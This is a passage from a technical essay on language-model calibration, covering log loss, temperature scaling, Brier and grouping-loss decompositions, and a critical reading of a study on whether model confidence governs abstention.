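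Models' confidence in their actions can be just as unreliable. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had three small Llama models write commands for outside software, and used the product of the token probabilities as the confidence that a command was correct. The models' calibration errors, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, were 0.18, 0.23 and 0.31.

Stated confidence is no more reliable than log-probability confidence. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.32 for log-probability confidence in a test on trivia questions. The log-probability figure ranged from 0.24 to 0.40 depending on the style of the prompt. Whether stated confidence measures the chance of being correct is a separate question.

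The models in these studies are smaller or older than the most capable models of 2026. Outsiders may also lack access to token probabilities. Plaut and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because the company's interface did not provide any.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "Sugeno" 70% of the time in the training text and with another name 30% of the time. If the model gives Sugeno a probability of q, its average loss is

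−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If an outcome occurs 70% of the time and the model assigns it probability q, the model's expected log loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The loss is lowest when q matches the true frequency, because overconfidence adds more loss when the outcome doesn't occur than it saves when it does.

However, the relevant frequency is how often a claim appears in the text. If people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts their writing well will give Sydney a substantial probability. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say.

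A real model won't reach the minimum everywhere. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that it should still avoid one simple kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. Suppose it gives them a combined probability of 0.8, but they make up only 70% of real text. Now multiply the probability of each of these texts by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average loss becomes

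L(s) = constant − 0.7 ln s + ln(0.8s + 0.2)

At s = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of L is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. In general, the size of the slope equals the gap between the model's combined probability and the true one. A model with a large gap could lower its loss by adjusting a single number, so training is likely to have removed most of that gap.

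The argument covers one cut-off at a time, and a model needs little knowledge to be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have no calibration gap.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this reasoning to meanings. Suppose that, for each question in a group, a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, but those meanings are right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of those answers slightly less likely. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

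Such an adjustment is only easy if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its probability will be divided between possible answers. It doesn't need to identify the correct one. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Across Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, calibration was better where the add-on's predictions were accurate. This also explains why reasoning interferes with calibration, since a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start.

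This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a calibrated model to have information about its confidence before it answers. But the add-on shows only that this information is easy to extract, and predicting which answers a model will give is different from deciding whether to answer.

The log-loss argument is also weaker for long outputs. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared models' uncertainty over text they generated with the models' log loss on human text. Earlier work had found that this uncertainty rises as the generated text gets longer. Cao and colleagues found that errors build up at a similar rate in models with 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, so increasing model size barely helps.

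Even where pretraining produces good calibration, it gives the model little incentive to abstain. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no factual errors but would predict text very poorly. A calibrated base model that is unsure of a date can spread its probability over many dates and then produce one of them. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

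### What post-training changes

Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. Suppose that Sugeno is the right answer with probability 0.7 and another name with probability 0.3, and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says Sugeno with probability q earns on average

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

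This is highest at q = 1, so the model should always say Sugeno. Its confidence then rises to 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%. Under log loss, the same facts led to a confidence of 70%.

Training on people's preferences between answers can have a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of a Mistral model and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four newer open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after fine-tuning on examples.

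However, post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their base versions on trivia questions. GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose post-training combined example answers and reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.120, against 0.146 for its base model. DeepMath-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its base model's. The two models also differ in other ways, so the combination of methods may not explain why only GLM-4-Z1-32B's calibration improved.

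### Repairing the curve with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T, can undo much of this overconfidence. With two options and T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.95 becomes 0.76, and 0.60 becomes 0.54. The model still gives the same answers, so its accuracy does not change. The ranking of questions by confidence rarely changes either.

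Kadavath and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of one of their post-trained models on three different tests. In that case, post-training had mostly made the model's confidence more extreme and left the information in it intact. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

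Temperature scaling applies one constant to every input, so it can't correct different errors in different subjects. A temperature that corrects overconfidence on chemistry might make the same model underconfident on history. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) raises this problem and instead calibrates over groups of inputs, which may overlap.

Choosing the constant normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids this by using the base model's confidence to calibrate its post-trained version. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also calibrates post-trained models against their base versions. The base model's own calibration limits how well this approach works.

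In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on every test after recalibration. But recalibration gives the same new value to every answer that had a probability of exactly 1. Even when ECE is low, it therefore can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones among the 22.7% of MMLU answers that had this probability.

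Subramani and colleagues used a simple recalibration to reduce the calibration error of the worst-calibrated of their three models from 0.31 to 0.04. They also scored an agent that ran a command only if its confidence was above 0.9, with 1 point for a correct command and a loss of 9 for a wrong one. Using the original confidence, the agent lost 1.5 points per task on average. After recalibration it scored 0, the same as an agent that never runs a command. Recalibration prevented the losses but did not help the agent find commands that were safe to run.

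### Adjusting confidence late in the network

Models may also contain parts that work much like temperature scaling. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer of models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write mainly to directions in the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. They affect the scores through normalisation, where the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before calculating the scores.

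For example, suppose the part of the residual stream that determines the scores has length 3. An entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, so the total length becomes 5. Normalisation divides by the total length, so the part that determines the scores ends up with length 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 instead of 3 ÷ 3 = 1. All the token scores shrink to 60% of what they would have been, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 1.7.

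In *Calibration Across Layers* (2025), Joshi, Ahmad and Modi tracked confidence through the layers of several open models as they answered MMLU questions. They found a correction phase in the later layers, in which the models adjusted their confidence after largely settling on an answer. They also found a direction in the residual stream that they could alter to improve calibration without reducing accuracy.

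Neither mechanism has to represent whether the model should answer. For example, a neuron that flattened the probabilities by the same amount on every multiple-choice question could lower the ECE considerably without containing any information about which questions the model would get wrong.

Scaling all the scores equally also leaves the most probable token unchanged. If a model always picks that token, an entropy neuron can lower its confidence in "Sugeno" from 95% to 60%, and the model will still answer "Sugeno". The neuron can affect whether the model answers or abstains only if the model picks its tokens partly at random, or if the neuron does more than change the scale.

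### Training for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q with each answer, and gave them the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being correct is p, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p. With a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, but loses 0.27 if it states 90%. The training improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

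But this reward does not encourage a model to abstain. If a model answers and states its true chance of being right, p, as its confidence, it earns p² on average, which is above 0 unless it has no chance of being right. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it earns 0, so the model does better to guess and state a low confidence. Abstention is worthwhile only if it scores higher than a wrong answer, as it does under the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues.

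The gains reported by Damani and colleagues are in accuracy and stated confidence, and don't show that the models became more likely to say "I don't know" when the prompt had not offered that option. Researchers have also trained models to abstain, but usually by rewarding or demonstrating abstention itself, so any change in behaviour can't be credited to better calibration. Abstention learned this way may also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt, and the model stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line.

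## What can a calibration curve establish about a model's internal state?

A language model can arrive at a good calibration curve through pretraining, through a reward for accurate confidence, or because an experimenter rescaled its scores. The curves may look the same, so a curve reveals little about what produced it. In an invented example, three models each answer 1,000 questions, half about geography and half about engineering prizes, with no option to abstain. Each model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 450 are correct, and 500 with a confidence of 0.3, of which 150 are correct.

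Model A assesses each question separately. It has high confidence on half of the questions in each subject. In both subjects, it answers 90% of those questions correctly and 30% of the rest.

Model B has only learned its average accuracy in each subject. It assigns 0.9 confidence to every geography answer and 0.3 to every answer about prizes, no matter how easy or obscure the question is.

Model C outputs the same confidence as model B, but its activations perfectly separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A probe could identify all 600 correct answers, even though the model's output confidence reflects only its average accuracy in each subject.

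All three curves lie exactly on the diagonal, so each model's ECE is 0. The models also have the same distribution of confidence. Together, the curve and the distribution determine the number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, so any measure that uses only confidence and correctness has the same value for all three models. For example, each model's AUROC is 0.81.

### Forced answers contain no decisions

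The experimenter needed an answer to every question to draw these curves, so the data contain no decisions about whether to answer. A model's forced-answer curve would be the same whatever the model did when free to abstain. The table shows some possible policies and their scores at an answering threshold of 0.75, where a mistake loses 3 points.

| Policy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score |
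|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | −600 |
| Answer a random half | 300 | 200 | −300 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only when confidence is 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 300 |
| Answer only when confidence is 0.3 | 150 | 350 | −900 |
| Answer only what model C's activations mark as correct | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The calibration curve is compatible with every row, including the perverse policy of answering only when confidence is low. A perfectly calibrated model that doesn't use its confidence to decide when to answer loses 600 points. A policy that uses the confidence scores can gain at most 300 points, and using model C's hidden information would raise that maximum to 600.

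A curve drawn from volunteered answers has a different problem, because it can make a model look badly underconfident even when the model abstained on exactly the right questions. Suppose model C can abstain and uses its hidden information to decide when to do so. It answers 450 geography questions and 150 prize questions, all correctly, but still attaches confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. Its ECE on these answers is (450 × 0.1 + 150 × 0.7) ÷ 600 = 0.25.

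If the answers a model volunteers when it could abstain are correct more often than forced answers with the same confidence, the decision to answer must depend on something related to correctness that the confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers make the same kind of comparison in monkeys, between trials the animals chose to take and trials they had to take. With a language model, the comparison works only if the model's answers stay mostly the same when the prompt adds an option to abstain.

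### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

Weather forecasters faced the limits of calibration long before language models existed. One of their standard measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here the event is a correct answer, and lower scores are better. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives more simply:

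Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct at each confidence level. It resembles a squared version of ECE, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share correct. Uncertainty is the overall share correct multiplied by the overall share wrong, so it depends on the answers and not on the confidence.

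For each of the three models:

- reliability = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0
- resolution = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09
- uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. Siegert shows how to obtain the same parts from the Brier scores of different forecasts. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.24, which is the uncertainty. Separating the answers into two groups lowers the score by 0.09, which is the resolution. Reliability, here 0, is the amount by which perfect recalibration would lower the score. Bröcker, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), extended the result to every strictly proper score, meaning one that a forecaster can optimise only by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

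*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into groups and choosing a probability for each group. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days, sorts the days perfectly but is miscalibrated. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

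The third forecaster also shows that poor calibration is weak evidence against an internal estimate. Good sorting improves the Brier score, but the score can't distinguish models A, B and C, because it depends only on their outputs.

### Differences within a confidence level

A Brier score of 0.15 can mean very different things. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, happen to use the same figure as an example. It could come from a classifier with the best possible probabilities on a problem that involves a lot of chance, or from one with poor probabilities on a problem that involves almost none. They use a decomposition that separates the two cases:

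expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true probability varies among cases with the same confidence. For example, a calibrated classifier may estimate a 60% risk of cancer for every patient in a group, and 60% of them may have it. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, compared with only 20% of the other half. The classifier then underestimates the risk for the first half and overestimates it for the second, and the calibration curve shows neither error.

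Given model C's activations, the probability that an answer is correct is always 1 or 0. The variance of that probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 among answers with a confidence of 0.3. The two groups are the same size, so the grouping loss is the average of these variances, 0.15, which equals the whole Brier score.

This figure depends on what information we count as available. If model A's activations carry no information about correctness beyond its confidence, its grouping loss relative to those activations is 0 and the full 0.15 is irreducible. The same is true of model B if its activations carry information only about the subject. Relative to the questions themselves, however, all three models have a grouping loss of 0.15 if each always gives the same answer to the same question, because the wording of the question then determines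 whether the model gets it right. Nalisnick and colleagues treat calibration in general as relative to some grouping of the inputs, and note that statisticians call the choice of groups the reference class problem. For studying internal states, the relevant groups are those that the activations can distinguish.

Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they can't measure grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a minimum. They take cases with similar confidence, use a decision tree to split them by activations near the end of the network, and compare the share correct in each part on separate data. If answers with a confidence of 0.7 split into two halves that are 60% and 80% correct, the grouping loss is at least 0.01, and more if the chance of being correct also varies within each half. They also correct for chance differences between small groups, and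 for differences that arise only because they combined cases with slightly different confidences.

Most of the 15 image classifiers tested showed substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, and recalibration didn't remove it. The classifiers showed little or none on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a language model that classified questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics it hadn't been trained on, but no evidence of it on familiar ones. A calibration curve may therefore hide more when the test data differ from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended this work to models that generate text.

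More recent models resemble model C to some extent. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of six language models to predict whether the models' outputs were correct. They scored each classifier by how useful its confidence would be for deciding which outputs to trust, averaged over all thresholds. The best possible score was 1.

| Task | Raw output confidence | Best recalibrated output confidence | Best activation-based classifier |
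|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Commands for outside software | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

On the software commands, the classifier that scored 0.88 had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the recalibrated output confidence. The classifier was still more useful, because the activations contained information that the output confidence lacked. On summaries, the activations added almost nothing. In their main method, the researchers also averaged the activations over the whole output, so a classifier may rely on features of the answer that were not available when the model began to write it.

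### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about individual questions can be calibrated simply by giving the overall average every time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of events, without knowing even the average or anything about the process behind the events.

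Each day, a forecaster announces a probability of rain and then sees whether it rains. An opponent, Nature, chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the share of days with that forecast on which it rains. Randomising the forecasts prevents this because Nature can no longer predict them exactly.

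A short proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) limits the forecaster to a finite set of probabilities, such as whole percentages, and treats calibration error as the forecaster's loss in a game against Nature.

1. Suppose Nature first has to reveal its strategy, which may itself be random. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed value. Over a long enough period, the calibration error will be small.
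2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy that Nature might choose.
3. The minimax theorem applies to games of this kind, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. It implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that works against all of Nature's strategies, without seeing them first.

Checking calibration on parts of the sequence makes the test harder to pass, but it can still miss simple patterns. If the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, even though rain always follows two dry days. Foster and Vohra also describe a theorem by Sandroni, which shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that gives a result after a fixed number of days and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

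In these results, the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast and can adjust. A language model taking a test with fixed weights usually doesn't find out whether it was right, so its confidence on new questions has to come from its training and the prompt. Good calibration on unseen questions is therefore evidence that the model learned something that carries over to them, even if that is only its average accuracy in each subject.

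The theorem also concerns what a forecaster can achieve against an opponent over a very long sequence. It doesn't imply that training produces a strategy like the ignorant forecaster's, and log loss rewards resolution as well as calibration. A model with an AUROC of 0.81 has some information about which answers are correct, while the ignorant forecaster may have none. The theorem supports only the conclusion that passing a calibration test doesn't prove that a forecaster knows the process that produced the outcomes. The example of model B is more relevant to language models, because a model could easily learn its average accuracy in each subject.

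### What a recalibrated curve describes

Suppose a fourth model, D, gives the same answers as model B but assigns 0.99 confidence to the geography answers and 0.80 to the others. Its ECE is 0.295. An experimenter compares its answers with the answer key and writes a rule that replaces 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.80 with 0.3. The corrected curve is perfect, but the rule is in the experimenter's software and model D hasn't changed.

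The difference matters when someone uses the curve to predict behaviour. If model D compares its own confidence with a threshold of 0.75, it answers everything and scores −600. If outside software applies the threshold to the corrected confidence, the score is 300. The corrected curve describes the model and the rule together, so it can't show what model D would do without the rule. Temperature scaling has the same problem when the experimenter chooses the constant.

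In a note on forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability but can't improve resolution. Foster and Hart propose a method that makes such corrections as the forecasts come in, by replacing each predicted chance of rain with how often it rained after the same forecast in the past.

Some corrections add information that the model did not provide. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.6 for every answer. If the experimenter looks up the subject of each question and substitutes 0.9 for geography and 0.3 for prizes, the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81, entirely because of the experimenter's records. Evidence about a model's internal state should therefore start from the uncorrected confidence, and researchers who report corrected figures should state what information the correction used.

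### What outputs do establish

Uncorrected confidence can still reveal something about a model's activations. If the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, information about correctness must be present in the activations from which the confidence was calculated. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, which states that processing a signal can lose information about something else but can't create it:

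I(activations; correctness) ≥ I(confidence; correctness)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the three-model example, the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is 0.97 bits, and knowing the confidence reduces it by 0.30 bits. Each model's activations must therefore carry at least 0.30 bits of information about correctness, and Model C's carry the full 0.97 bits.

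In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they measured the difference between its scores for the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91, depending on the model and the test. The residual stream must therefore have carried information about answerability.

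A model can get an answerable question wrong, so answerability is not the same as correctness. The information also did not always lead the models to abstain. On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and its direction matched what the models then did in about 98% of all cases.

The inequality is also easy to satisfy. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so the prompt must carry at least as much information about correctness as the activations do. That doesn't mean the prompt contains an estimate of whether the model can answer it. Likewise, activations can carry this information without any part of the network representing it as a single quantity that other parts can use. Model B satisfies the inequality just by representing the subject. The result also doesn't show that a network uses this information when deciding whether to answer, because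 the network could calculate informative token probabilities and abstain for unrelated reasons.

Confidence measured by repeated sampling supports a weaker conclusion about any single run. The experimenter calculates it by comparing many answers, so the activations in one run might not contain information about how much those answers agree in a usable form.

Some researchers go further and treat a confidence score as the model's credence, its own degree of confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think language models plausibly have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that, even if models have credences, the usual experimental techniques may fail to measure them. In model C, for example, a confidence of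 0.3 would poorly describe an internal state that already distinguishes every right answer from every wrong one.

### Ranking the output measures

The following measures are in order of how much they can contribute to the case for a should-I-answer variable.

| Measure | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve and ECE | Confidence matches the share of correct answers | Whether the model can tell any two answers apart |
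| AUROC, resolution and risk-coverage curves | Confidence carries information about correctness | Whether it reflects the question or only the subject |
| Meta-d′ | Confidence uses much of the evidence behind the answer | Whether confidence affects the decision to answer |
| AUROC within each subject | Confidence distinguishes between questions in the same subject | Whether confidence affects the decision to answer |
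| Item-level prediction of abstention | The model tends to abstain on the questions where its confidence is low | Whether low confidence causes the abstention |

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system answers more questions, starting with those where confidence is highest. In the three-model example, 10% of answers are wrong at 50% coverage and 40% are wrong at full coverage. A policy based on model C's activations would make no errors at 60% coverage. These curves are more informative than AUROC for someone with a target error rate, because two signals with the same AUROC can have different error rates at high confidence. However, experimenters usually draw these curves by applying thresholds to forced answers, so they show what a policy could achieve rather than what the model does.

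Meta-d′ addresses a different weakness of AUROC, which is that easy tasks can raise it. The invented rat described earlier senses the difference between two odours with some error. If its confidence is the distance of the sensed value from zero, the AUROC of that confidence is 0.67 when the true difference is 1 and 0.88 when it is 3, even though the rat forms its confidence in the same way both times.

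Signal detection theory corrects for this by comparing d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes between two alternatives, with meta-d′. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person used all the available evidence to form them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of that evidence is lost. A ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information beyond what determined the answers, which would be especially interesting in a search for a separate internal estimate.

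The method needs a task with two alternatives, and most questions people ask language models don't have that form. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) calculated M-ratios for open questions. The July 2026 version withdrew them and uses a measure based on mutual information instead, because the calculation derived d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced the ratio close to 1. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ wherever the task allows it, but acknowledges recent challenges to the claim that the M-ratio is independent of ability and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

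Measuring AUROC within each subject can distinguish model A from model B. Model A's AUROC is 0.81 in both geography and engineering prizes, while model B's is 0.5 in both because its confidence never varies within a subject. This check can mislead if the subjects are too broad. A model that had learned only its average accuracy for capitals, rivers and mountains would still pass if geography were treated as a single subject. Comparing models trained on different text, as Kadavath and colleagues did, is a stronger check because it shows whether a model's confidence depends on what that particular model knows.

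Only the last measure in the table involves decisions. Researchers first make the model answer every question to measure its confidence, then ask the questions again and let it abstain, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o. They can then test whether confidence predicts abstention on individual questions, including questions in the same subject, though a positive result would show only a correlation.

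If models B and C both abstained on every prize question and answered every geography question, their answers and confidence scores could also be identical. No output measure could then distinguish the models, and only a probe of their activations would show the difference.

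## Does a model's confidence govern whether it answers?

If a model's confidence governs whether it answers, its confidence when it must answer should predict which questions it skips when it has the choice, and changing its confidence should change what it skips. Kumaran and colleagues tested both predictions in a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The models had to answer every question in Phase 1 and could abstain in Phase 2. In Phase 3, the researchers altered one model's activations while it was deciding whether to answer, and in Phase 4 they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

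They conclude that models work in two stages, forming a confidence signal and then comparing it with a threshold. The experiment gives good evidence that confidence and abstention are linked, and that researchers can change how often a model abstains by intervening inside the network. It gives much weaker evidence that the intervention changed the model's confidence rather than the decision itself. Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal by October 2026, so the objections below rest mostly on the paper's own methods and figures.

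### Forced and free answers

The 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions. A small model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated.

When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could choose "5" to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. The researchers ran both tests on three other models. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results cover only models that already abstained more often.

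| Model | Accuracy when forced | Abstention when allowed | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

(The paper prints 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen in the last column, which doesn't match its own shares of right and wrong answers. The table uses those shares.)

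All four models were more accurate when they could abstain, but the gains were small given how many questions they skipped. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.1%, which is closer to what it would have achieved by skipping questions at random (about 64%) than by answering only the 43.4% of questions on which its Phase 1 confidence was highest (roughly 82%). The 82% estimate assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with the AUROC of 0.746 that the paper's supplement gives for GPT-4o. (The main text gives 0.90, which would make the estimate higher.) In Koriat and Goldsmith's recognition test, students who had to answer every question were about as accurate as GPT-4o, but being free to skip raised students' accuracy to 84.4%, and they still answered more than half of the questions.

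One reason may be that the models partly reconsidered the question when the prompt changed. GPT-4o's Phase 1 answer was still its most probable real option on only 82% of the questions in Phase 2, whereas the students changed 1.1% of their answers. Phase 1 confidence also predicted Phase 2 confidence better on the questions the models answered than on those they skipped. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model reassesses the options when its confidence is low, and they acknowledge that Phase 1 confidence is not what determines whether the model answers in Phase 2.

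### What predicts abstention

The researchers compared confidence with three other things that might explain which questions GPT-4o skipped. The first was difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 runs with the options in different orders. The second was a retrieval score, which measured how closely the question matched text found by searching Wikipedia. The third was ten numbers from a sentence embedding model that summarised the question's content and wording.

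| Single predictor of GPT-4o's abstention | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Question embeddings | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 |

Pseudo-R² measures the proportion by which a predictor reduces log loss. Someone who always predicted a 56.6% chance of abstention would have an average loss of 0.684 per question. Knowing the model's confidence lowers this by 10.6%, to 0.612. Perfect predictions would give a pseudo-R² of 1.

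Confidence was the best of the four predictors. When the researchers used all four together, its standardised effect was about nine times as large as that of any other. A 0.1 increase in confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, so most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-4o will abstain remains after its confidence is known. Adding the other three predictors raised the figure only to 0.139.

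The researchers also measured the rival explanations crudely, which put those explanations at a disadvantage. The retrieval search failed on 32% of the questions, and the researchers scored those as zero. The ten embedding numbers retained only 23% of the variation in the full embeddings, so a model could follow a fairly specific rule about topics that these numbers would not capture.

The comparison between confidence and difficulty is also flawed because the difficulty score averages over different orders of the options, whereas Phase 1 confidence comes from a single order. If the same order lowered GPT-4o's confidence in Phase 1 and made it more likely to abstain in Phase 2, confidence would predict abstention better than difficulty for a reason that has little to do with the model's knowledge.

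The advantage of confidence is less clear for Gemma, the only model whose activations the researchers steered. Difficulty, retrieval and embeddings together reached a pseudo-R² of 0.084, the same as confidence and difficulty together. Adding confidence to all three raised the figure to 0.143, so confidence did add predictive information that the other three lacked.

These results also depend on temperature scaling. With the three other measures included, GPT-4o's unscaled confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.044 to 0.063, and its scaled confidence raised it to 0.153. For Qwen, unscaled confidence left the pseudo-R² at 0.055, while scaled confidence raised it to 0.121. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that scaling better measures the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation is that the unscaled probabilities are bunched close to 1, where the regression can't use the differences between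 them, and scaling spreads them out. No evidence shows that the model rescales its own confidence this way before deciding whether to answer.

The regression also gives an indifference point, the confidence at which a model is as likely to abstain as to answer. For GPT-4o, the paper puts it at about 77%, which appears to come from the regression with all the predictors. The coefficients for confidence alone give 2.746 ÷ 4.871, or 56%, so GPT-4o's implicit threshold is less certain than the 77% figure suggests. The other models' indifference points were 38% for Gemma, 67.5% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. The change from abstaining to answering was gradual in all of them.

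### What choosing "5" means

The Phase 2 prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and an instruction to choose "5" if none was clearly correct. Every question did have a correct option. A model that chose "5" may therefore have been judging the options and not its own knowledge.

A model can be certain of the correct answer and still be right to reject every listed option. Suppose it is certain that Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award, but the list contains four other names. It should choose "5" with full confidence because the correct answer is missing. A model with no information about the award should also choose "5", but because it is uncertain. Phase 1 confidence can't be used to distinguish these cases, because a model that has to pick an option when none looks right will probably spread its probability over several, whether or not it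 has learned the real answer.

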